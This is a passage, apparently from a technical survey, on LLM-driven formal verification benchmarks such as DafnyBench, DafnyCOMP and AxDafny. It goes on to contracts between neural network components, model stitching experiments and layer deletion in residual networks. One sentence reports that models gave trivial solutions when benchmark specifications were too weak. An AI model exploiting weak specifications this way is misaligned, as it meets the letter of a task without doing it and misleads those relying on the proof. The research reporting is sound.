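Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because its proofs, unlike Dafny's, must deal with the limited range of machine integers. Most tasks involve a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines long.

Models solve many more problems when they get feedback from the verifier. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of DafnyBench in one attempt and 92.7% with up to 20 attempts, each using Dafny's error messages from the last. On 250 competition problems that required both code and proof, GPT-5.5 alone solved 11.6% in one attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4% overall but only 28% of the hardest problems. For proofs in Coq (now called Rocq), *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general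 coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 outperforms systems built specifically for proving.

These scores measure the local part of verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that DafnyBench does not fully test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or construct a proof that fits into a large code base.

### Chains of functions

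DafnyCOMP is a benchmark for the contracts between functions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built it as follows:

1. They took functions from a collection of programming exercises and joined two to five of them into a chain, so that the output of each becomes the input of the next. They kept 1,200 chains that passed their tests.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains from Python into Dafny, piece by piece, and revised each program up to ten times in response to the verifier's errors. This produced 564 verified programs.
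3. Xu and colleagues kept 300 of them and removed the contracts, along with the clauses that help to prove termination.
4. They asked 13 models to write the contracts again so that the program would verify.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs within eight attempts, and most models succeeded on less than 2%. Nearly all the answers were valid Dafny. Xu and colleagues give an average success rate of 3.69%, but the scores they list for the individual models average about 1.3%. The 2026 version adds 100 programs whose functions do not form a simple chain. The best model tested in that version succeeded on 2% of the chain programs.

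The most common failure, in 39% of the 900 cases analysed, was a contract that didn't fit the contracts of neighbouring functions. In one example, a model left out the postcondition that the sum of a number's digits is never negative. The function was correct, but the next function required a non-negative input, so the proof failed at the call. `Sort` had the same problem when its contract did not guarantee that the original elements were kept. In another 22% of cases, the contracts or invariants contradicted the code, and in 14% the model failed to carry an argument through many steps, such as showing that each pass of a loop preserves the invariant.

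Xu and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to reason compositionally and attribute this to their architecture, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. DafnyBench removes invariants and assertions, while DafnyCOMP removes contracts, so a difference in scores may come from the kind of text removed as well as from the number of functions. Results also depend on the test conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced verified versions of 47% of the chains when it worked piece by piece with the verifier's errors and could choose the code and contracts itself, but succeeded on 3.33% when asked to restore the missing contracts in eight attempts. The models in the 2025 version are also older than those Breen and colleagues used.

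Later work suggests that agents can write contracts that fit together if they can revise them. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system in which agents work on different modules of a C program in parallel. Each agent makes assumptions about the other modules, and the agents revise their contracts in either direction when assumptions and guarantees do not match, whereas bi-abduction works from the bottom up. The system proved that programs of more than 20,000 lines are free of run-time errors, such as invalid memory accesses. Earlier automatic methods had reached roughly 1,000 lines. Like Infer's contracts, this result does not establish that a program computes the right answer.

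### Choosing what to prove

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that when an attempt fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the model could not find the proof. A bad specification can also go unnoticed when the proof succeeds. In a sample of successful solutions from their benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. The models gave trivial solutions when the specifications allowed them.

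A correct specification may still omit something that users need. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified solutions to the easy and medium competition problems on the original tests. Of 127 verified programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the cause was the translation from Dafny into Python, which can be slow. The specifications also set no limit on time or memory, so a model could choose a slow method that was easier to prove correct.

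The same issue affects large projects that use existing code as the specification. OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and Theorem, starts from fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed random bytes to a library to try to make it crash. For each harness, an AI agent proves that no input below 64 megabytes can crash the compiled program. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project covered 239 harnesses across 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A proof typically runs to about 600,000 lines. It covers only one harness and the calls it makes, so other programs that use the library get no contract to rely on.

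Lim and colleagues illustrate the gap with a small library for reading data in pieces. In simplified form, its reading function is:

```
read(len):
    if pos ≥ cap then return 0
    if len > cap then len := cap
    copy len bytes, starting from position pos
    pos := pos + len
```

Here `cap` is the total number of bytes and `pos` is how many the caller has already read. The third line should limit `len` to `cap − pos`, the number of bytes left. The harness opens the data, reads once while `pos` is 0, and closes it, so the mistake makes no difference and the proof succeeds. But if a caller reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read starts at position 40 and continues 16 bytes past the end.

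An ordinary contract for `read` would have exposed the bug without the need to consider a sequence of calls. The proof of the body would have to cover every value of `pos` from 0 to `cap`, and the copy is safe only if `pos + len` is at most `cap`. When `pos` and `len` are both 40 and `cap` is 64, the sum is 80 and the copy is unsafe.

Lim and colleagues instead propose a verification harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and allows only those that respect the library's rules, such as not reading before opening. A proof about the harness covers every caller that follows the rules. An AI agent extracts the rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers then check the harness by hand. The proof is harder because it must handle sequences of any length and data that the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries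 as challenges for others to prove.

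## What a contract inside a network would have to be

To serve as a contract, a statement about one part of a network would have to let people reason about the rest of the network without looking at that part's weights.

### Five conditions

A contract inside a network would need a boundary where one can read off what passes from one component to the next. A cut between two layers of a transformer is a clean boundary, because the later layers receive only the running vectors at that point. The boundary of a single attention head is less clean, because the head adds its output to vectors that other components also write to. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a network's computation need not divide into layers, because some circuits run across several of them.

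The contract also needs a rule for translating activations, which are lists of numbers, into statements such as "plural noun". The rule has to be restricted, because an arbitrary rule can make a false statement fit. Suppose a component receives a positive number x and passes on 1/x, and someone claims that it passes on x. If the translation may take reciprocals, the claim fits. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example of this kind and shows that allowing only linear translations exposes the error. For x = 1, 2 and 4, the component passes on 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The straight-line rule that recovers the first two inputs is 3 − 2v, where v is the value passed on, but it turns 0.25 into 2.5 instead of 4.

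Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted. They also tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They replaced the part of an activation that supposedly held one of the algorithm's variables with its value from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. With a powerful enough translation, it always did, even though the untrained models could not do the task.

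The third condition is a range of inputs on which the claim holds, which corresponds to a precondition. The range has to include everything that the neighbouring components can send, but making it too wide also causes problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that uses camera images to compute the next point a car should drive to. They note that trying to prove a claim for every possible combination of pixel values always turns up counterexamples, such as images without texture, which experts reject because such images don't occur in practice.

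The guarantee must cover every property that downstream components rely on, which the first contract for `Sort` failed to do. In a 50-layer transformer, 47 later layers can read the output of a component in layer 3, and any of them may use a detail that the guarantee omits.

Finally, the contract must limit side effects. Palumbo and colleagues treat networks as programs without side effects, since each operation only turns inputs into outputs. But a component that writes to the shared stream can change entries that later components read. Suppose the stream has three entries, and a head's contract is that it adds 1 to the first entry when the subject is plural. The head still meets this contract if it also adds 0.3 to the third entry, which a later MLP uses for the verb's tense, but a proof that treats the third entry as unchanged is then wrong. The contract therefore needs a frame condition,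 which specifies the parts of the stream that the head leaves unchanged.

Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, reaches a similar list by considering how to exchange parts between separately trained networks. For each meaning s, a protocol defines a set of valid vectors. The sending part must produce one of these vectors whenever its input has meaning s, and the receiving part must give the right answer for all of them. If both obligations hold, the combination is correct whoever built the parts. Bagheri stresses that a successful exchange between particular networks does not establish this, because it tests only the vectors those networks sent.

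### Four candidates

| Candidate | Inputs covered | Strong enough for later components? | Limits side effects? | Short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the vector | all | no | no | yes |
| Range seen in training | those that stay in range | for some properties | only within the range | yes |
| List of interpretable features | mostly those like the test data | only if later components use nothing else | only for listed features | often |
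| "Whatever keeps the output the same" | any chosen set | by definition | by definition | no |

The shape of a vector is the number of its entries, for example 768. It is already a full contract, since a designer chose it, and a programmer who joins two layers with different shapes usually gets an error message. But it is as weak as the types that a stack and a queue share. The architecture also guarantees a few facts for every input. For instance, the weighted average that an attention head computes is never longer than the longest vector it averages. None of these facts shows that the network's answers are right. Where a network feeds other software, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for much more than an output format, including a statement of how uncertain the network's values are, so that later components do not treat a prediction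 as an established fact.

Cheng and colleagues used the range of activations seen in training, in three steps:

1. They ran the network on training data and recorded the smallest and largest value of each entry at a layer near the output, for example −0.1 and 0.6.
2. They tried to prove that the remaining layers give no unsafe output for any vector within those ranges.
3. They proposed a monitor that raises a warning whenever a value leaves its range while the car is driving.

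This is the non-circular assume-guarantee rule, except that the monitor replaces the proof that the earlier layers satisfy the assumption. The safety guarantee is therefore conditional, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out for this kind of method. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason.

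Separate ranges can also be too coarse. If two entries a and b are always equal in training and both run from 0 to 1, their ranges still allow a = 0 and b = 1, which never occurred. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring entries.

These proofs also had to express conditions such as "the road bends right" in terms of the activations, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier on the layer's values to detect them. For "there is traffic in the next lane", the classifier did little better than chance. They attribute this to layers near the output dropping information that the output does not need. A clear statement about the input may therefore have no counterpart at the boundary.

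A contract at the boundary can express more if it is written in terms of interpretable features, which are properties of the input that people can name and the network represents. Palumbo and colleagues use one translation from activations to features and another back. They require a human-readable program over the features to match the network, both component by component and cumulatively, on all but a small share of inputs. Their example is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its first block turns the formula into a list of clauses, and its second tries the possible assignments of true and false, of which there are 32 for five variables.

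The evidence comes from randomly generated formulas of this size, so the claim covers only inputs of that kind. A list of features also doesn't establish whether later components use something in the vector that is not on the list. The list can even be true but uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues note that "a mathematical function" is a valid description of any component, so they require a description detailed enough to reconstruct, within a tolerance, what the component computes.

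The last candidate allows any activation that leaves the network's output unchanged. It is related to the weakest assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes such an assumption about a neural network's outputs from a finite-state model of the rest of the system, and uses it for run-time monitoring. In that work, the safety property comes from outside the network. Inside a network, the rest of the system is all the later layers, and the obvious way to check whether a vector is allowed is to run them. Bagheri notes that, in general, a set of valid vectors may have an exact definition but no efficient test for membership. A comparable contract for `Sort` would be "leave the array in any state from which `Occurs` gives the right answer". A correct `Sort` satisfies this contract, but the contract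 does not help anyone prove `Occurs` correct.

### Regularities and contracts

Suppose a component's activation stays between −0.1 and 0.6 on a million inputs, then reaches 0.9 on the next. If the range were a postcondition in Meyer's scheme, the component would be faulty. But if the range is only what a researcher observed, the component is not faulty, and the researcher has to widen the range.

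The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* draws on Raymond Turner's work to distinguish a model from a specification. The two may contain the same information, but people correct a model if it disagrees with the system, whereas they correct the system if it disagrees with its specification. Turner says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing it describes.

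A thought experiment shows why a trained layer lacks such a specification. Two layers are trained together to multiply a number x by 6. The first multiplies x by a weight w, and the second multiplies the result by a weight u. Every pair of weights whose product is 6 does the task perfectly:

| Network | w | u | Passed between the layers when x = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
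| B | −2 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The number between the layers is a code that only those two layers share. If someone joins the first layer of A to the second layer of B, the output is −6. Both layers do exactly what they did before, so neither is at fault. (Experiments that join the layers of real networks test how far their codes differ.)

Now suppose that training is unfinished and both weights are 2, so the network outputs 4 when its designer wanted 6. The network as a whole is wrong, but nothing determines which layer should have multiplied by 3. The usual training method calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts them all, without assigning the error to a particular layer. With a squared error and a step size of 0.05, both weights move from 2 to 2.4, and the output becomes 5.76.

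The same ambiguity exists in hardware, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a gate computes "and" if people choose high to stand for true, and "or" if they choose high to stand for false.

If a component's function were simply whatever it does, no behaviour could count as a malfunction. The encyclopedia gives the example of an app that filters out calls from call centres. If the app began to block the user's own contacts, that would count as a new function under this definition.

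### The sceptical argument

The arbitrary code is part of a broader argument against finding contracts in trained networks:

1. A proof about a large system needs short promises between the parts.
2. Such a promise must hold for every input that the neighbouring parts can send.
3. Training rewards only the final output.
4. So trained networks offer no such promises.

Promises need to be short because path counts multiply, but software proofs have managed with less than ideal ones, such as seL4's kernel-wide invariants. If machines write and check the proofs, as they largely did for xv6, the promises can be longer than a person would tolerate, as long as checking them takes less work than analysing the whole network at once. It therefore matters how quickly the promises lengthen as the network grows. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives some hope. Every efficiently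 computable function splits into a manageable number of pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and deep networks of manageable size can approximate such functions. This shows that some network with simple pieces exists for the task, but not that training will find it.

A contract for a network component needs to cover only the vectors that earlier layers can produce, because a claim that fails only on vectors that never occur does no harm. Some researchers also accept a small error rate on the vectors that do occur. But nobody knows exactly which vectors the earlier layers can produce, and the set changes when someone edits a component. Average results on a test set cannot show that a contract holds across this set, so the useful evidence comes from searches for counterexamples and from proofs about whole regions of inputs. Such proofs are possible in some cases. For example, *Formal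 Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used network verifiers to find circuits in vision models with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs.

Training can influence the weights in ways other than rewarding the final output. Many training procedures add a penalty for large weights, such as the sum of their squares. In the example, that sum is 13 for networks A and B and 37 for C. The smallest sum for any pair with product 6 is 12, when both weights are about 2.45 or both are about −2.45. Minimizing the penalty therefore reduces the infinitely many possible codes to two, even though the penalty is computed from the weights and not from what passes between the layers.

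Regularities also arise in real networks without being trained for. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match with the algorithm they tested. Researchers can test how dependable such regularities are by training a network several times, with different starting weights and training algorithms, and comparing what passes between its layers. Designers can also train for regularities directly, as Bagheri does by adding a term to the training objective that favours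 intermediate vectors with an agreed meaning.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a component can have a property that nobody rewarded, and someone may prove it afterwards. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and the tool described in *Prophecy* (2025) look for rules of this form:

For every input, if pattern σ holds at a given layer, then P holds of the output.

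The pattern σ may be that one neuron is on, with a value above 0, and another is off. P may be that the network scores one label above another. A rule that σ implies P is in effect a Hoare triple for the later layers, with σ as the precondition and P as the postcondition. But the earlier layers do not guarantee σ, and the rule doesn't apply to inputs that don't produce it. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* also warns that a rule found at the input may cover only a handful of inputs, and that one too close to the output may be uninteresting. How useful these rules are depends on how many inputs a short set of them covers, and on whether the rules for one layer establish the patterns that the next layer's rules need.

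People can also impose a guarantee after training, as Cheng and colleagues did by turning an observed range into a condition for a monitor to enforce. A value outside the range is a violation, but the network may not have made an error. They read the violation as a hint that the training data were incomplete or that the car had left the conditions it was designed for. This answers the sceptic only if the monitor rarely raises a warning in ordinary driving and the range is narrow enough to prove something useful.

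## Joining the layers of different networks

In the multiplication example, joining the first layer of one network to the second layer of another gave −6 instead of 6. A layer between them that multiplies by −1 would restore the right answer. In model stitching, researchers apply the same repair to real networks by joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. They then measure how much accuracy the joined network loses.

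### How a stitching experiment works

Suppose A and B are two trained networks. The experimenter cuts both after some layer, and we can call the layers before the cut the front and those after it the back. The experiment has four steps:

1. Freeze the front of A and the back of B, so that their weights no longer change.
2. Put a connecting layer between them. It must come from a restricted family, usually linear maps, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
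3. Train only the connecting layer, on the task that B performs.
4. Measure the error of the joined network on test data and subtract the error of B.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the result the stitching penalty. If S is the family of permitted connecting layers, then

penalty = (lowest error of "front of A, then s, then back of B" over all s in S) − (error of B).

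If B gets 5% of the test images wrong and the joined network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that B's later layers work better with A's early layers than with B's own.

Joining networks this way resembles testing software by replacing one procedure with another that meets the same contract. The later layers of B correspond to the unchanged caller, and the connecting layer corresponds to an adapter, such as a line of code that converts miles to kilometres.

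The comparison fails because a programmer writes a software adapter from the two specifications, but these networks have none. Training instead adjusts the connecting layer until the final answers are right, so the layer may do some of the task itself. In the multiplication example, an untrained first layer with a weight of 0.01 works perfectly with a second layer of weight 3 if the connecting layer multiplies by 200. With single numbers, any front with a nonzero weight would pass the test. In a larger network, a front can fail because a linear connecting layer can only recombine what the front has already computed. The penalty is also an average over test data, whereas a contract covers every input that satisfies the precondition.

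### Which networks could be joined

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. They took the back from AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories and gets 43% of them wrong. The fronts came from networks trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), or on both. They trained every connecting layer on ImageNet. These are the errors of the joined networks:

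| Cut after layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on both | Front trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With no connecting layer, the error was above 99%, which is close to guessing. The first two layers were almost interchangeable whatever the training data, while the fifth was more specific to its task.

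Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined networks of the same design that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. With ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the original at most cuts. It did worst at the earliest cut, where it kept 80% of the original accuracy.

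They also joined a front trained on ImageNet to a back trained to label photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. At the last cut, the joined network kept 97.0% of the original accuracy, but always giving the more common answer for each attribute would achieve 87.6% of it. The joined network kept 9.4 of the 12.4 points above that baseline, or about three quarters.

Bansal and colleagues tested six designs, including a transformer for images. When two networks of the same design differed only in their starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 points at any cut. It was at most about 5 points when one network was trained on labelled images and the other on unlabelled ones, with a simple classifier added at the end. Even the front of a network trained only to tell animals from objects could serve as the first half of one that sorts images into ten classes.

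Some penalties were negative, meaning that the back of a network did better with another network's front than with its own. A front trained on 25,000 images improved a back trained on 10,000, and a wider front improved a narrower back. Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and that networks with very different representations would fail the test.

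Bansal and colleagues' main control was an untrained front with random weights. The penalty was high at late cuts, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task by itself. The penalty was low at early cuts, so a successful stitch there is weak evidence that the two networks learned anything in common. They also tried retraining the entire back instead of inserting a connecting layer, but that method could fail to distinguish a trained front from an untrained one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests using an untrained front to measure unwanted learning by the connecting layer.

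### Capacity, training objective and depth

The results depend on what the connecting layer can compute. A layer that could compute anything could translate almost any activation into any other, much as an unrestricted translation matches any network to any algorithm. In an image network, an activation is a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. Bansal and colleagues' connecting layer applies the same linear map at every position, so it cannot move information between positions. Even with this restriction, the layer for their transformer is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 weights.

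Letting the layer also combine neighbouring positions, in squares of up to 9 by 9, hardly changed the error. But both networks in this comparison were trained, so it doesn't show whether a more powerful layer would help when the front layers are untrained.

A second choice is how to train the connecting layer. In direct matching, it is trained to reproduce the activations that B's own front layers produce for the same inputs. In task training, it is trained so that the joined network gives the right answers, or the same answers as B. Csiszárik and colleagues found that task training worked almost perfectly on ResNet-20, while direct matching worked fairly well at many cuts but failed badly at several.

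Direct matching can fail because it treats all differences alike. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first ranges from −100 to 100, and the back ignores it. The second is either 0.1 or −0.1 and decides the answer. A connecting layer that gets the first entry wrong by 5 has a squared error of 25 but doesn't change the answer. One that flips the sign of the second entry has a squared error of only 0.04 but makes every answer wrong.

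Task training has the opposite weakness, because it accepts any vector from which the back produces the right answer. Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to keep the accuracy while making the activations less similar to the originals. Similarity, measured by centred kernel alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.92 in their ordinary ResNet stitches. In this experiment it fell below 0.7, and the accuracy barely changed. So the back works on a wider set of vectors than its own front sends. This helps anyone who wants to replace the front, but it means that high accuracy does not show that the new vectors resemble the old ones.

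*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes task training as too forgiving and direct matching as too strict. It proposes an intermediate objective that requires the joined network to reproduce B's activations from the cut up to the second-to-last layer.

The depth of the cut also matters, and cuts in the middle are the most informative. If the cut comes just before the final classifier, the back is a single linear layer. Together with the connecting layer, it can amount to a new linear classifier trained on A's activations, so we learn much more about A than about B. At the earliest cuts, even an untrained front may be good enough.

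Matching depths are not required either. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that late layers of one small network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. A successful stitch therefore does not establish that the layers on either side of the cut do corresponding work. (Moving layers around within one network is a separate experiment, because it uses no trained connecting layer.)

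### Networks that use different information

The main criticism of stitching is that it can succeed between networks that have learned quite different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network could classify these images by colour or by shape. To control which it learned, they trained some networks on images where only colour predicted the label, and others on images where only shape did.

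The front layers of a colour network were then joined to the back layers of a shape network, and the connecting layer was trained on the images where colour and shape agree. Wherever the networks were cut, the joined network was more accurate than the original shape network. Such a result is usually taken to mean that the two networks represent the same information, although here one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

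One possible explanation is that the colour front also passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits, and a back trained on grey digits. The joined network was 100% accurate on colours at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the original digit network on digits.

They also replaced the output of the front layers with random vectors, one for each of the ten classes, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. With a connecting layer trained on these vectors, the back layers of the digit network were as accurate as they had been on real images.

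A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a front turns red images into (1, 0) and green ones into (0, 1), and a back outputs "0" when it receives (2, 1) and "1" when it receives (−1, 3). The linear map that takes (a, b) to (2a − b, a + 3b) sends red to (2, 1) and green to (−1, 3). The joined network then labels the colours correctly, even though the images contain no digits. The front only has to keep the classes apart. Smith and colleagues support this explanation by showing that accuracy falls when they add more noise so that the groups overlap.

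This is also why the control with an untrained front does not address the criticism. At late cuts, an untrained front fails because it does not separate the classes well enough, but a front that separates them by the wrong property still passes.

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks (ResNet-50) and harder data. One network learned from Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer reveals the category, so that the network has to use shape. Another recognised ten species of birds from pictures of their songs. The table gives the accuracy of the joined networks at four of the six cuts:

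| Front → back | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Back's original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

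The noise result is the strongest, because joining works from the middle of the network onwards. The birdsong result is weaker, because the joined network overtakes the original only at the last cut, where the classifier is all that remains of the birdsong network, and because the two figures come from different tasks. The second row shows that not all networks can be joined. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Stylized network did not separate its own classes well enough.

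Another experiment shows that the connecting layer can change what an activation stands for. Smith and colleagues cut a digit network and joined it to itself, but trained the connecting layer on shifted labels, so that the right answer for a 0 was "1", for a 1 was "2", and so on. The joined network learned the shifted labels, especially at later cuts. If the layers after the cut depended on the activations before it having a fixed meaning, this test of the interface should have failed.

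They also dispute that a negative penalty shows one front is better than another. A colour front improved on the shape network's accuracy, and at some cuts a shape front improved on the colour network's accuracy, so by that reading each front would be better than the other. Joining a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, which suggests that the connecting layer does more than translate.

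Most of these experiments differ from Bansal and colleagues' design because they train the connecting layer on a task that the back was never trained for. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say it was needed to exclude leaked information. The first experiment with coloured digits follows the original design, but information could still leak there. One could therefore still defend stitching as a test of whether two networks can work together, while giving up the claim that they have learned the same thing.

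*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts that stitching can mislead in this way, and says this happens because stitching doesn't take invariances into account. An invariance is a change to the input that makes no difference to the network. For example, a network that classifies by colour gives the same answer if someone replaces a red 3 with a red 8, but one that classifies by shape does not. Comparing the two networks on such altered images could tell them apart even if ordinary test images could not, but someone has to know which alterations to try or find a way to generate them.

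### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large language models from the same family. They trained two linear maps, one in each direction, to predict one model's residual stream vectors from the other's on the same text, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. This is direct matching, so the maps never learn from the correct next token and can't learn the task in the way Smith and colleagues describe.

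The table shows the loss for next-token prediction, where lower is better:

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small front, large back | Large front, small back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A loss of 2.36 means the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 9.4%, and a loss of 3.28 means about 3.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to those of the original models. That is fair for the GPT-2 pair, where the small front and large back do about as well as the small model alone. Every other combination does noticeably worse than the small model, so the joined models have little use as language models, but they are useful for what the maps can carry from one model to the other.

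A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one is interpretable. Training an autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues reused one from a small model. They mapped the large model's running vector down to the small model's space, applied the autoencoder, and mapped the result back up. Because the maps are linear, the three steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the large model.

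The transferred autoencoder performed better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the large model. For Gemma, it left as much as 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. One reason is that the small model's stream has fewer dimensions, so the autoencoder can only find features in part of the large model's stream. It was more useful as a starting point for further training. With the Pythia pair, it reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%, including the computation used to train the maps.

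Single directions also transferred, with mixed results. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation. Averaged over eight datasets, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger one as probes trained there directly. A steering vector is a direction used to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make one Gemma model answer in a given language without being asked to, and transferred them to the other. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one made for that model, and for others it hardly worked at all. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well.

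In the GPT-2 pair, features of sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features of meaning, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly.

In the smaller GPT-2 model, removing one feature's contribution to a later attention head's input makes the head attend less to the marker at the start of the text. After transferring the feature to the larger model, the researchers found a head there on which it had the same effect. They also found, "somewhat mysteriously", that it had the opposite effect elsewhere in that model. A map between two streams translates a vector, but the vector's effect depends on the later components that take it as input, which differ between the models.

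All of these pairs come from the same family and use the same tokens, and Chen and colleagues trained the maps on ordinary internet text. They leave open whether the results hold across families or for conversations with a chat model.

### What a designer could rely on

An engineer might want to replace the front of a network and keep the back. A successful stitch shows that, on inputs like the test data, the new front provides enough information for the back to give accurate answers after a linear translation. The engineer could use the joined network for such inputs and estimate its error rate from the measured penalty.

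An engineer cannot learn from the result what the vectors at the cut mean, because the connecting layer can reassign their meanings, as it did with the shifted digits. The result is also little help in predicting how the network will handle new kinds of input. If a front that relies on colour replaces one that relies on shape and the colours later change, accuracy collapses, and the engineer could not have foreseen this from the stitching experiment. Stitching therefore supplies two of the conditions for a contract, a boundary and a restricted translation, but no guarantee stated in terms that the author of another component could use.

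A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from a random starting point sometimes produced a poor connecting layer when a good one existed, so the measured penalty may be larger than the true one.

The work grows with the number of parts. If ten fronts and ten backs share a contract, 20 proofs, one for each part, are enough to show that every combination is safe. Stitching requires a separate connecting layer and test for each of the 100 pairs.

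## Skipping, repeating and reordering layers within one network

Joining two networks required a trained connecting layer. The layers of a single transformer don't need one, because they all take in and return vectors of the same length. An experimenter can therefore delete, repeat or move a layer without any training and measure how the predictions change. If the middle layers worked in any order, they might share an interface that nobody designed.

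### Deleting blocks from image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tried this on residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified small CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer's output replaces its input.

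Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly. After losing ten blocks, the 110-layer network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. The error also rose smoothly as more pairs of blocks were swapped.

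Their explanation starts from the formula for a network with three blocks:

output = x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x)) + f3(x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x))).

Data can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original but still more than 17 trillion. Veit and colleagues compared the paths to an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are averaged, so losing a few does little harm.

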